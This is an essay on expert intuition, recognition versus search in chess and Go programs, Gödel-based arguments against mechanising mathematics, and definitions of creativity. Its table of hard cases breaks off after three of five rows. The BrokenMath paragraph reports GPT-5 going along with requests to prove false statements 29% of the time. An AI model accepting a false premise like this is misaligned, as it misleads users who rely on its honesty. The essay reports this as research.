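People use the word "intuition" for at least three things. One is an expert's fast judgement, such as a chess master's sense of the right move. Another is a hunch that comes before any reasons for it. *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) describes a former curator of the Metropolitan Museum of Art who glanced at a supposedly ancient Greek statue that the Getty Museum was about to buy. He felt that something was wrong, though specialists had examined the statue for a year and judged it authentic. Its age was still in dispute when Zander and colleagues wrote, so the story is a good example of a hunch but weak evidence that hunches are right.

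Philosophers, however, often use "intuition" for the way a statement can seem true as soon as someone understands it, such as the statement that a triangle has exactly three sides. Osbeck and Held note in *Rational Intuition* that Descartes named intuition and deduction as the two acts of the mind that give us knowledge, and thought intuition was more fundamental.

The dispute about search concerns fast judgements and hunches. Anyone who says that these are trial and error out of sight is proposing an explanation of how people guess well, and experiments can test it. Whether a philosopher's seeming gives a good reason to believe something is a question about justification, which experiments on chess players won't settle. (Arguments from Gödel's theorems that mathematical intuition cannot be computed are a separate matter.)

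### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched. The masters' advantage lay mainly in generating better candidate moves, so they spent their time on good moves while weaker players worked out the consequences of bad ones.

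De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces in the right place, and weaker players did much worse.

Chase and Simon repeated this with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did equally badly, and worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master's memory was better only for positions like those in real games.

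Their explanation is that short-term memory holds only about five items, but an item can be a whole group of pieces. A master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five, which Chase and Simon called chunks. Someone who reads English can remember KNIGHT as one item, but has to remember GHIKNT letter by letter. The master in the experiment recognised four of nine further positions as coming from games he knew, yet he recalled those hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so he was relying on familiar parts of the board and didn't need to know the whole game.

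Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows at least 50,000 such patterns. If the master associates many of them with suitable moves, he or she can see a good move without working it out. Simon later generalised this to all expert intuition, which he described as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

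An experiment with one player at each level is weak evidence for such a general claim. Larger studies have confirmed the main result, but they also found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. A more serious objection is that remembering where the pieces stand is not the same as choosing a move. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' slow and fast games and found that the players made more and worse blunders when they had less time. So looking ahead still matters at the highest level, as Simon accepted.

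A chess master's quick judgement might be ordinary reasoning done very fast. Chase and Simon wrote that perception comes to do what slow deduction once did, which leaves open whether the old steps have disappeared or only become faster. Memory for mirror-image positions provides some evidence on this. Swapping the left and right sides of a board preserves every attack and defence, so a player who rapidly worked out these relations should remember the reflected position equally well. Players remember it less well, which suggests that they have stored particular patterns on particular squares.

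### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein admired experts' intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitions go wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed.

Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who have no time to compare lists of options. He expected them to weigh up two courses of action, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they saw a flaw, they tried to correct it, and they turned to the next most plausible option only if they couldn't. A commander whose first idea works has rejected nothing, so this is not a search in any informative sense. When the first idea fails, the process becomes a short search that tries the most plausible options first. However, the evidence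 comes from interviews, and commanders could not have reported options they had rejected unconsciously.

Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting such judgements. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and neonatal intensive care nurses have detected infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses could not say how, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, their answers revealed cues not yet in the medical literature. Some of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

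Someone who picks individual shares has no such cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

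Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because an intuition from long practice feels the same as one from a crude shortcut. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, nearly everyone's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton give the wrong answer, although checking it takes a few seconds.

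Mathematics seems to meet both conditions fairly well, because it is full of regularities and a proof gives unusually clear feedback. That may be why Poincaré's certainty on the omnibus was some evidence that he was right, though he sometimes felt as certain of elegant ideas that were false. But a research mathematician may wait months to learn whether a hunch was right, whereas a chess player often finds out within the hour.

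### Hunches that come before reasons

On Simon's account, partial recognition should also produce hunches, in which people sense that an answer exists, or where it lies, before they can say what it is. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues tested this in *Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (1990) with triads of words like those in the Remote Associates Test. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* gives the example of "goat", "pass" and "green", which all go with "mountain", while nothing links "spoon", "lion" and "ticket". Bowers and colleagues found that people who could not find the linking word could still tell, more often than by chance, which triads had one.

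In another of their tasks, people saw clues to a single word one at a time and guessed after each. Their wrong guesses tended to get closer in meaning to the answer before they found it. So the flat warmth ratings that Metcalfe and Wiebe recorded on insight problems do not prove that people were making no progress, since they may have been getting closer without feeling it.

Sweklej and Balas (2024), in *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, added an unrelated word to each triad and gave people five seconds to look for the odd one out. When people could offer no linking word, they still picked the odd word 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Flashing the linking word for 80 milliseconds beforehand raised this to about 58%. Without the flash, people who had no solution were no more confident about these sets than about sets of four unrelated words, so their confidence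 did not reflect the information they had about the answer.

The usual explanation is that each word activates related ideas in memory. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* describes how activation from three linked words converges on the same concept, while activation from unrelated words fades. Sweklej and Balas add that linked words are therefore easier to process, which produces a slight pleasant feeling that people use as a clue. This process doesn't propose and reject candidates one by one. Many ideas do become slightly active at once and most come to nothing, so one could stretch the term and call it a parallel search, but it would still be guided entirely by the links people have learned.

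These hunches are real but modest, since people in the unaided condition chose the wrong word more than half the time. A person can also spot an odd word from direct links among the other three, without sensing the missing fourth word.

A more famous experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), seemed to give a stronger result. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues gave people four decks of cards. Each card from two of the decks paid $100, but occasional penalties led to an average loss of $250 per ten cards. Cards from the other two paid only $50, but smaller penalties left an average gain of $250 per ten cards. Players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat slightly more before choosing from the bad ones, before they could say which were which. They expressed a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the game at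 about the 80th. Bechara and colleagues inferred that bodily signals of emotion had guided the players unconsciously.

The earlier researchers had asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would choose if they had to stay with it. In every round of questions, starting after the 20th card, most students rated highest a deck that had paid well for them so far. They rated such decks highest more reliably than they chose them. The detailed questions might have taught the students something, but their overall choices did not differ significantly from those of 20 others who were asked the original questions.

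Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so an unconscious signal could still have come first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured sweating in 32 people and tested their knowledge as they played. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards, later than Maia and McClelland had suggested. Their skin responses before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks before then. Responses after a loss did differ in this early period among people who later showed knowledge, so bodily responses may have contributed.

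Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory concerned emotion, whether or not the player is aware of it. Some patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This is a fair defence of the idea that people need emotion as well as knowledge to change their behaviour, but it does little to restore the experiment as evidence of a wise unconscious. The word puzzles are better evidence that people can know something before they can say it.

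### How a network stores past searches

Computer programs can show where an intuition comes from. A program can search all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and record in a table the best move for each of the 5,478 positions that can occur. It then plays perfectly by looking up each move, without search or chance, although search produced every entry in the table.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to list in a table, but a neural network can serve as a compressed, approximate version of that table. Programmers give it a position, compare its output with the desired answer, adjust its millions of internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for a very large number of positions. Because the network uses the same numbers for every position, it also gives sensible answers for many positions that were not in its training.

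*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), by Google DeepMind's David Silver and colleagues, describes AlphaGo. Its policy network gave each possible move a probability. The network learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, predicting the human move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second kind of network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead using the policy network as its generator and the value network as a large part of its evaluator. Even without looking ahead, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

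In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. The policy network's output, AlphaGo's nearest equivalent to a first impression, had put the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. People often cite the move as an example of machine intuition, but AlphaGo chose it because it rated the move more highly after looking ahead with the value network's help.

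AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. It started from random settings and played against itself, searching at each position. Programmers then trained its network on these games to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. The improved network guided better searches, which gave it better moves to learn from. Although the finished network had learned from a great deal of search, searching during play still made it much stronger. On its own, the network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With search, the rating was 5,185. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

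For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Stockfish, a very strong chess program that looks ahead, to score the moves in ten million games, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained a network to predict these scores. It reached a rating of 2,895, a grandmaster's level, in fast online games against people, without ever examining the position after the opponent's reply. Against other programs, its rating was only about 2,300.

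Even "without search", the network rejected candidates, typically a few dozen, because it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. AlphaGo's policy network avoids even this comparison of candidates, because it produces all its probabilities at once.

A network might also look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero. On a set of tactical puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network seems to have learned to represent future moves and use them in choosing the current one. Following one line of play is not yet a search, because it does not require rejecting any alternatives, but the finding makes it harder to say that a trained network merely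 looks things up. A chess master who sees a good move at a glance may also be doing more than recognizing a pattern, though nobody can inspect the master's thinking as closely.

### Tao's "sense of smell"

In *The Bitter AGI Lesson*, the machine-learning engineer Iman Mirzadeh treats intuition as the heuristic that guides a search and says models acquire it by learning the statistics of their data. He thinks AI systems already have better intuition than people but still lack formal reasoning.

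The mathematician Terence Tao said nearly the opposite in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he thought AI lacked a mathematical sense of smell, the feeling that something in an argument is wrong. Its proofs could look flawless yet contain mistakes no human would make, and it struggled to tell when it had made a wrong turn. Tao granted that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, had something like this sense for board positions. With a similar sense for proof strategies, an AI could judge whether splitting a problem into two parts had made it easier.

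Learned intuition would be an evaluator for unfinished work, like the one that reduced the search for a 40-step proof from 10⁴⁰ paths to 4 × 10¹⁰. Such an evaluator is harder to learn for proofs than for Go. Every game of Go has a winner, which gives some evidence about the value of each position in it. When an attempt at a proof fails, the strategy may have been bad or the mathematician may have given up too soon.

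Some later evidence supported Tao. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition problems to ask for proofs of false statements. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the falsehood 29% of the time. A mathematician with a good nose would have been suspicious more often. But models have improved a great deal since. The mathematicians who examined the AI-found proof about points one unit apart said the model worked methodically once it reached the key idea. This is close to the ability Tao found missing, so his remark no longer describes the best systems well. However, we can't tell from a successful proof how much a sense of smell contributed, because many attempts and a reliable checker can partly make up for a poor one.

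### How much intuition depends on earlier search

Recognition can end the regress in which every search needs another search to guide it, because the guide can be a memory that the situation triggers without any trial and error. This guidance is also not random, since a master who sees the same position twice will usually have the same impression.

The memory may well have come from a search. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case, because it began with only the rules and learned solely from its own searches and games. It also comes closest to demonstrating Campbell's claim that trials that start out blind can produce the knowledge that later guides a thinker. But a child learns to tell dogs from cats because other people point them out, and doesn't need to search for anything. AlphaGo's original policy network learned in a similar way from human games. Campbell could reply that someone must have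 done the searching first. That is plausible for good moves in Go but rather strained for dogs, which people could see without first trying out hypotheses about them.

This counts against the claim that intuition is deliberate creative thought that goes unobserved. A clerk who has memorised the product of two numbers recalls it without multiplying. Similarly, past work can explain why an intuition is good even if that work isn't repeated each time the intuition occurs.

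### Good hunches in unfamiliar territory

Simon's account is weakest where there is nothing familiar to recognise. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel had lost its heat protection in an unexpected way. Their experience with ordinary fires had not prepared them for this.

Trained networks have the same weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a specially trained opponent could beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. It won by steering the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which rarely occur in normal play. KataGo was looking ahead during these games, but its search relied on a learned evaluator that misjudged these positions.

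An expert can sometimes recognise that a case is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein describe physicians who notice that a patient's symptoms fit no category they know and then begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. This recognition is valuable, but it only prompts the search and does not provide the answer.

Kahneman and Klein nevertheless extend Simon's account to creative intuitions, which they say also depend on finding valid patterns in memory. Their example is a puzzle that asks which word goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", though everyone accepts it once they hear it. But the three links are already in most people's memories, and the puzzle's author knew that one word connected them, whereas people trying to make a discovery have no guarantee that such a connection exists.

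Zander and colleagues describe Wagner Dodge, who led a crew of firefighters in Montana in 1949. When a grass fire was about to overtake them, he lit another fire in front of him and stepped into the burnt patch, where the flames had nothing left to burn. He survived, but most of his crew died. Dodge knew that fire needs fuel, but by their account he had never heard of anyone escaping this way. Zander and colleagues class his idea as an insight because the plan could not have come from memory, though what he remembered about fire could help him see that it would work.

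Poincaré's idea on the omnibus is harder to classify. He saw that two sets of transformations were the same, which sounds like recognition, but he had worked with them before without noticing this. A defender of Simon can say that the match was in Poincaré's memory at a sufficiently abstract level and that some cue finally brought it out. But that only describes the event afterward unless the defender can say beforehand which resemblances mathematicians can recognize from memory and which they will miss.

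## The argument that mathematical intuition cannot be computed

A computer can do both hidden search and trained recognition. Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no computer program could fully have another kind of intuition, the ability to see that a mathematical statement is true. They claim this follows from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If they are right, neither a search, however well guided, nor a network trained on the results of searches could replace this ability.

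### Turing's intuition and ingenuity

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. He used "intuition" to mean making spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning and are often, but not always, correct. One of his examples is the judgement that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* quotes a letter of about 1940 in which Turing wondered whether "inspiration", the mathematician Max Newman's word, would be better than "intuition".

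A formal logic reduces the need for intuition. Mathematicians use intuition to accept the rules, then ingenuity to choose among the steps they permit. Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite set of rules could replace intuition altogether. Turing pointed out that in theory mathematicians can do without ingenuity rather than intuition. A machine can list all the theorems, as in the British Museum algorithm, and anyone who wants to prove one can wait until it appears, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience".

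Turing therefore used "intuition" more narrowly than people usually do. He meant the ability to judge what to accept as true. A chess master's feeling for a promising move helps decide what to try next, which counts as ingenuity in Turing's scheme. Because of Gödel's theorem, he thought no set of rules could fully replace intuition in his sense.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check whether a proposed proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman explains that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a formal system F is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

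Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "y is a proof of x" into a claim about numbers that a computer can check. He then constructed a formula G which means that no number is the code of a proof of G in F. If F proved G, some number would be the code of that proof, F could confirm this by calculation, and F would also prove the negation of G. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G means, so G is then true.

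F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G. It follows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Adding G as a new axiom gives a stronger system, but if that system is consistent, it too has a truth it cannot prove. Turing studied what happens when mathematicians keep adding axioms, even after infinitely many additions. They need ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers, to keep track of the additions. Most of the work is then mechanical, but someone has to recognise by intuition that a formula represents an ordinal, and all the difficulty can lie in that judgement. Turing noted that one of his logics could prove Fermat's last theorem, if it was true, but only if the user accepted that a certain formula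 represented an ordinal, which amounted to assuming the theorem.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, went further and argued that the mind cannot be a machine at all. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic it could ever prove are the theorems of some formal system.
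2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel formula G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. Therefore, whatever machine anyone proposes as a model of the mind, the mind can do something that the machine cannot.

Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all of them, since another machine could prove the formula. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a particular machine and not switch to another. Each improved machine will have a new Gödel formula, even if its designers program it to keep adding Gödel formulas to its axioms.

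Lucas did not think chance would help either. A machine that chooses at random among permitted steps can still prove only what its rules allow. Gödel's method would not work against a machine that also adopted new axioms at random, but Lucas thought such a machine would be a poor imitation of intelligence.

The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version concerns computations that never stop. All the computations that take one whole number as input can be numbered C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Let A be a procedure for showing that computations run forever, and suppose it is sound, meaning that it is never wrong. Given the numbers i and n, A then stops only if Cᵢ(n) never stops.

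Running A on the pair (n, n) is a computation with one input, so it appears in the list, say as Cₖ. When n is k, A(k, k) and Cₖ(k) are the same computation. If Cₖ(k) stopped, A would have shown that it never stops, which is impossible because A is sound. So Cₖ(k) runs forever. A cannot show this, but anyone who knows that A is sound can, by following this argument.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths by any algorithm they could know to be sound. He then argued that they do not use a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot know, and that the brain must therefore rely on physical processes no computer can simulate.

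### Whether we could know that our own system is consistent

Most critics dispute the premise that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To do better than F, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but here F is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines F as a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. A person could read every line and still be unable to tell whether the program produced only correct proofs.

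Lucas had answered that we must take ourselves to be consistent if we are to think at all. Putnam replied that Lucas had confused two statements. One is the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent, which most of us believe. The other, which Gödel's theorem concerns, is a very complicated statement about a particular program. Someone can believe the first without having any opinion about the second. In the same way, I may be sure that whoever wrote an anonymous letter knows how to write, but not know whether my neighbour does, even if my neighbour wrote it.

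In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) showed that three things cannot all be true of the same machine: that I can prove it includes basic arithmetic, that I can prove that I can prove everything it can, and that it can prove everything I can. Lucas rejects the last of these, but rejecting either of the others also removes the contradiction. So I may be a machine without being able to find out which one. In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

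Penrose argued that we could check the system piece by piece, since we would surely see that each axiom was true and each rule valid. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) objected that a simulated brain is not neatly divided into axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single rule might be about as complicated as the whole brain.

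In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) granted that we might be using an algorithm whose soundness we cannot recognise, but he thought this very implausible. He doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced mathematics, and thought it more likely that selection had favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But selection could equally have favoured a general, computational capacity for reasoning and learning, so the argument from natural selection supports neither side.

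### Mistakes and changes of mind

Human mathematicians also contradict themselves, and Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what such a machine can prove, because an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, including G. Lucas answered that our contradictions are more like malfunctions, because we withdraw them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

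That is a reasonable description of people, but it raises another difficulty. Lucas thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. Putnam pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover programs that can revise their answers. For example, a program asked whether a given computation will run forever can answer "yes" immediately, start running the computation, and change its answer to "no" if the computation stops. Its final answer is right in every case, which no sound formal system can achieve. But while the answer is "yes", nobody can tell from the program whether it is final.

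Penrose maintained that mathematicians' errors do not matter, because they can in principle be corrected, and that he was describing what ideal mathematical understanding could achieve. This makes his argument harder to refute but less relevant to brains. As Putnam said, finding the program that a real mathematician's brain runs is a different task from finding one for an ideal mathematician. Real people also prove only finitely many theorems in their lives, so a machine could print all of them.

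To see that G is true, people must judge whether the system is consistent, and they can be wrong about that. Even the logician Gottlob Frege did not notice that his own formal theory of sets was inconsistent.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. Suppose that F contains all the methods of proof available to me, or for short that I am F. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to it, the resulting system F′ is sound too, and its Gödel formula G(F′) is true. I worked this out using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains, so F′ can prove G(F′) too. But by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove G(F′), so I am not F.

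Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones, but he blamed the contradiction on a different assumption, that I know I am sound. Let S be the statement "I do not believe S". If I believed S, my belief would be false. Since I know that I am sound, I can conclude that I do not believe S. But that is S itself, so now I believe it, and I have contradicted myself. The reasoning does not assume that I am a computer. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it with certainty.

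Penrose answered that the paradox disappears if we consider only beliefs of the form "this computation never stops". He imagined a being that believes exactly the true statements of this form. It can privately reflect that it is always right without contradicting itself, because S is not one of the statements it has to judge.

This is a good answer to Chalmers's paradox, but the second argument still requires reasoning about "I am F" and about the soundness of the reasoner's own methods, and neither is a statement about whether a computation stops. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Unless logicians restrict them carefully, such notions lead to paradoxes such as the liar's "this sentence is false". *Penrose's New Argument and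 Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

Feferman did not discuss the second argument, but he questioned Penrose's view of how mathematicians come to trust a system. Penrose thought they must understand what the system is about and see that its axioms are true. Feferman replied that they can also prove the system consistent by assuming that a less doubtful one is. He also found several technical errors in the book, which Penrose acknowledged, but both agreed that these did not affect the main argument. Feferman made these criticisms even though he too thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer.

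### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious. In his Gibbs Lecture (1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*), he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He had in mind diophantine problems, which involve determining whether an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1 has solutions in whole numbers.

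Suppose a sound machine could prove exactly the arithmetic statements that humans can in principle prove. Its Gödel formula would be true, but neither the machine nor any human could ever prove it. Mathematicians can restate that formula as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, so humans could never settle whether that equation has a solution. The only way to avoid this is for human ability to exceed that of every sound machine.

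Koellner showed that Gödel's either-or statement is provable in a formal theory of truth and provability, but the statement leaves open which alternative is correct. Penrose recalled that as a student he was disturbed to think that some mathematical truths might be forever beyond human reason. But nothing guarantees that people can answer every question they can ask about whole numbers.

### Theorems proved by machines

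The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not refute Lucas or Penrose. Any theorem with a computer-checked proof is provable in some formal system, and neither man denied that machines could prove such theorems. Lucas expected machines to reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, and even to do it better than people. He denied only that one machine could reproduce every piece. Some machine can prove any given theorem, so a machine's proof of a single theorem could not show that he was wrong.

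These proofs do count against a looser belief, that people find hard proofs with a faculty no machine has. Feferman held a view close to this. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians search through all possible proofs until they reach the right one. He said they rely on heuristics, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and he thought machines cannot share the understanding this involves. He was right that mathematicians do not work by enumeration, but successful AI systems do not work that way either. Someone can still say that the machines do not understand their proofs, but that would mean understanding is not necessary for finding hard proofs.

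Machines have shown a great deal of what Turing called ingenuity. What he called intuition is harder to test through proofs, because people chose the axioms and the rules that computers use to check the proofs. A machine that finds a proof within those rules has not had to decide whether to accept a new axiom.

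## Defining creativity and testing for it

A machine that finds a hard proof produces something new and useful, but whether it is creative depends on what the word means. We can compare the definitions that philosophers and psychologists offer by applying each to a process that almost nobody would call creative. One such process is a program that draws 600 letters and spaces at random, roughly the length of a sonnet, prints them on a page and starts again. It contains no information about poetry and never evaluates its pages. The chance that a page will match a given sonnet is about one in 10⁸⁵⁹, so in practice the program prints only gibberish. But we can still ask what each definition would imply if it happened to print a sonnet.

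### Novelty and value

Suppose the program prints a new sonnet as good as Shakespeare's best. Under psychology's standard definition, something is creative if it is new and valuable, so the sonnet is creative. The definition requires value because the gibberish on the other pages is new too. Kant made this point in 1790, when he warned that there can be "original nonsense".

It is less clear whether the program itself is creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that people and processes are creative to the extent that they produce creative things. If we count those things, the program is more creative than any poet, because with unlimited time it would print every good sonnet of that length. But it is hardly creative at all if we measure the proportion of its output that is creative. The proportion seems the better measure here, but it can't be the only one.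 A scientist with one great idea among a hundred bad ones may well be more creative than a colleague whose ten ideas are all sound and modest.

Some philosophers doubt that creative things must be valuable, because people can be creative in fraud or torture. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a new method of torture qualifies if it works well as torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even this requirement. They think an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to hurt them much could still be creative if it was new and its inventor produced it in the right way. If they are correct, the "right way" has to exclude how the random program produces its gibberish, since nearly every page it prints is new.

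Boden distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in all of history, and only the first kind of novelty is necessary for creativity. Newton's calculus was creative whether or not Leibniz invented it first. But if the random program happened to print "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", the line would be new to the program too. Kronfeldner explains Newton's case by saying that he did not copy Leibniz. The program would not have copied Shakespeare either, so it would also meet her condition.

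A language model is harder to judge because a reader cannot tell from a good line alone whether it is new or comes from the model's training data.

### Surprise and foresight

Boden's own definition adds that a creative thing must be surprising. In her account, the surprise comes from combining familiar ideas (as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system), exploring an established style of thought, or changing the rules of that style. A sonnet from a program that picks letters at random would astonish any reader, but only because it was so improbable. The program has no ideas to combine and no style to explore. So its sonnet meets Boden's definition only if surprise depends on how readers react, rather than on the kinds of thinking she describes.

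In *What is Creativity?*, the computer scientist Hertzmann says that really creative works surprise the people who make them. When he paints, he starts with a vague idea, notices something else emerging, and works on that instead. A random program cannot meet this condition because it has no expectations.

Kronfeldner and Gaut set a weaker requirement. They hold that creative people cannot fully foresee what they will produce, since otherwise there would be nothing left to create. Gaut adds that nobody creates by following an exact plan that fixes both the result and the means. The random program fully meets this requirement, so lack of foresight cannot be what makes a process creative, even if every creative process involves some.

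### Whether creativity needs an agent

The most direct way to exclude the program is to require that a creative thing express its maker's agency. Gaut points out that a snowflake, a sunset and a pattern of dunes can be new and beautiful, but we don't call them creative, because no agent made them. Dustin Stokes, Elliot Samuel Paul and several other philosophers agree, and some add that the agent must have acted intentionally. If a snowboarder's tracks form a pleasing pattern when seen from above, the pattern is not creative, because the snowboarder didn't mean to make it.

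Stokes supports the requirement by arguing that "creative" is a term of praise and that people do not deserve praise for accidents. Gaut describes creativity as a disposition to produce new and valuable things through "choice, evaluation, understanding, and judgment". On this view, chance can provide material for people to work with, but it cannot create anything because it involves no choice or understanding, so nobody would have created the random program's sonnet, even if it were a fine poem.

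These philosophers can still allow chance in art. When John Cage composed *Music of Changes* in 1951, he tossed coins to select the sounds, their lengths and their loudness. But he had drawn up the charts he was selecting from, and he wanted a piece whose notes he hadn't picked himself. A defender of the agency requirement can credit him with that plan. Similarly, a programmer who built the random sonnet program as a joke about poetry might deserve some credit, even though the program deserves none.

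Stokes's argument from praise needs the further premise that calling something creative gives somebody credit for it, as calling a gift generous does. Praise alone does not imply a maker, since "beautiful" is also a term of praise and a snowflake can be beautiful without one. People usually do mean to give credit when they call an artist creative, but not everyone uses the word this way. The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim and, more recently, Boden have applied it to natural things such as trees and evolution, and the psychologists who use the standard definition do not mention agency.

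Hertzmann gives a different reason for looking beyond the product. He imagines an employee who knows no Spanish but writes a Spanish poem by following complicated rules exactly, perhaps rolling dice where the rules require it. Readers love the poem, yet most people would deny that the employee was creative. Hertzmann argues that computers also only follow instructions. He is probably right about the employee, but one reason we deny the employee credit is that whoever wrote the rules seems to deserve it. Nobody wrote the rules a trained network uses to choose its words, because it learned them from data. This makes the comparison with the employee less convincing, though it does not show that the network is creative.

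### Five hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly over cases in which something good arises without anyone planning it.

| Case | New and valuable? | Surprising to observers? | Did an agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey types a new and beautiful sonnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| A laboratory spill leads to a new product | Yes | Yes | Not the spill, but the product |
| Natural selection produces the first wing | Yes, for the animal | Yes | No |
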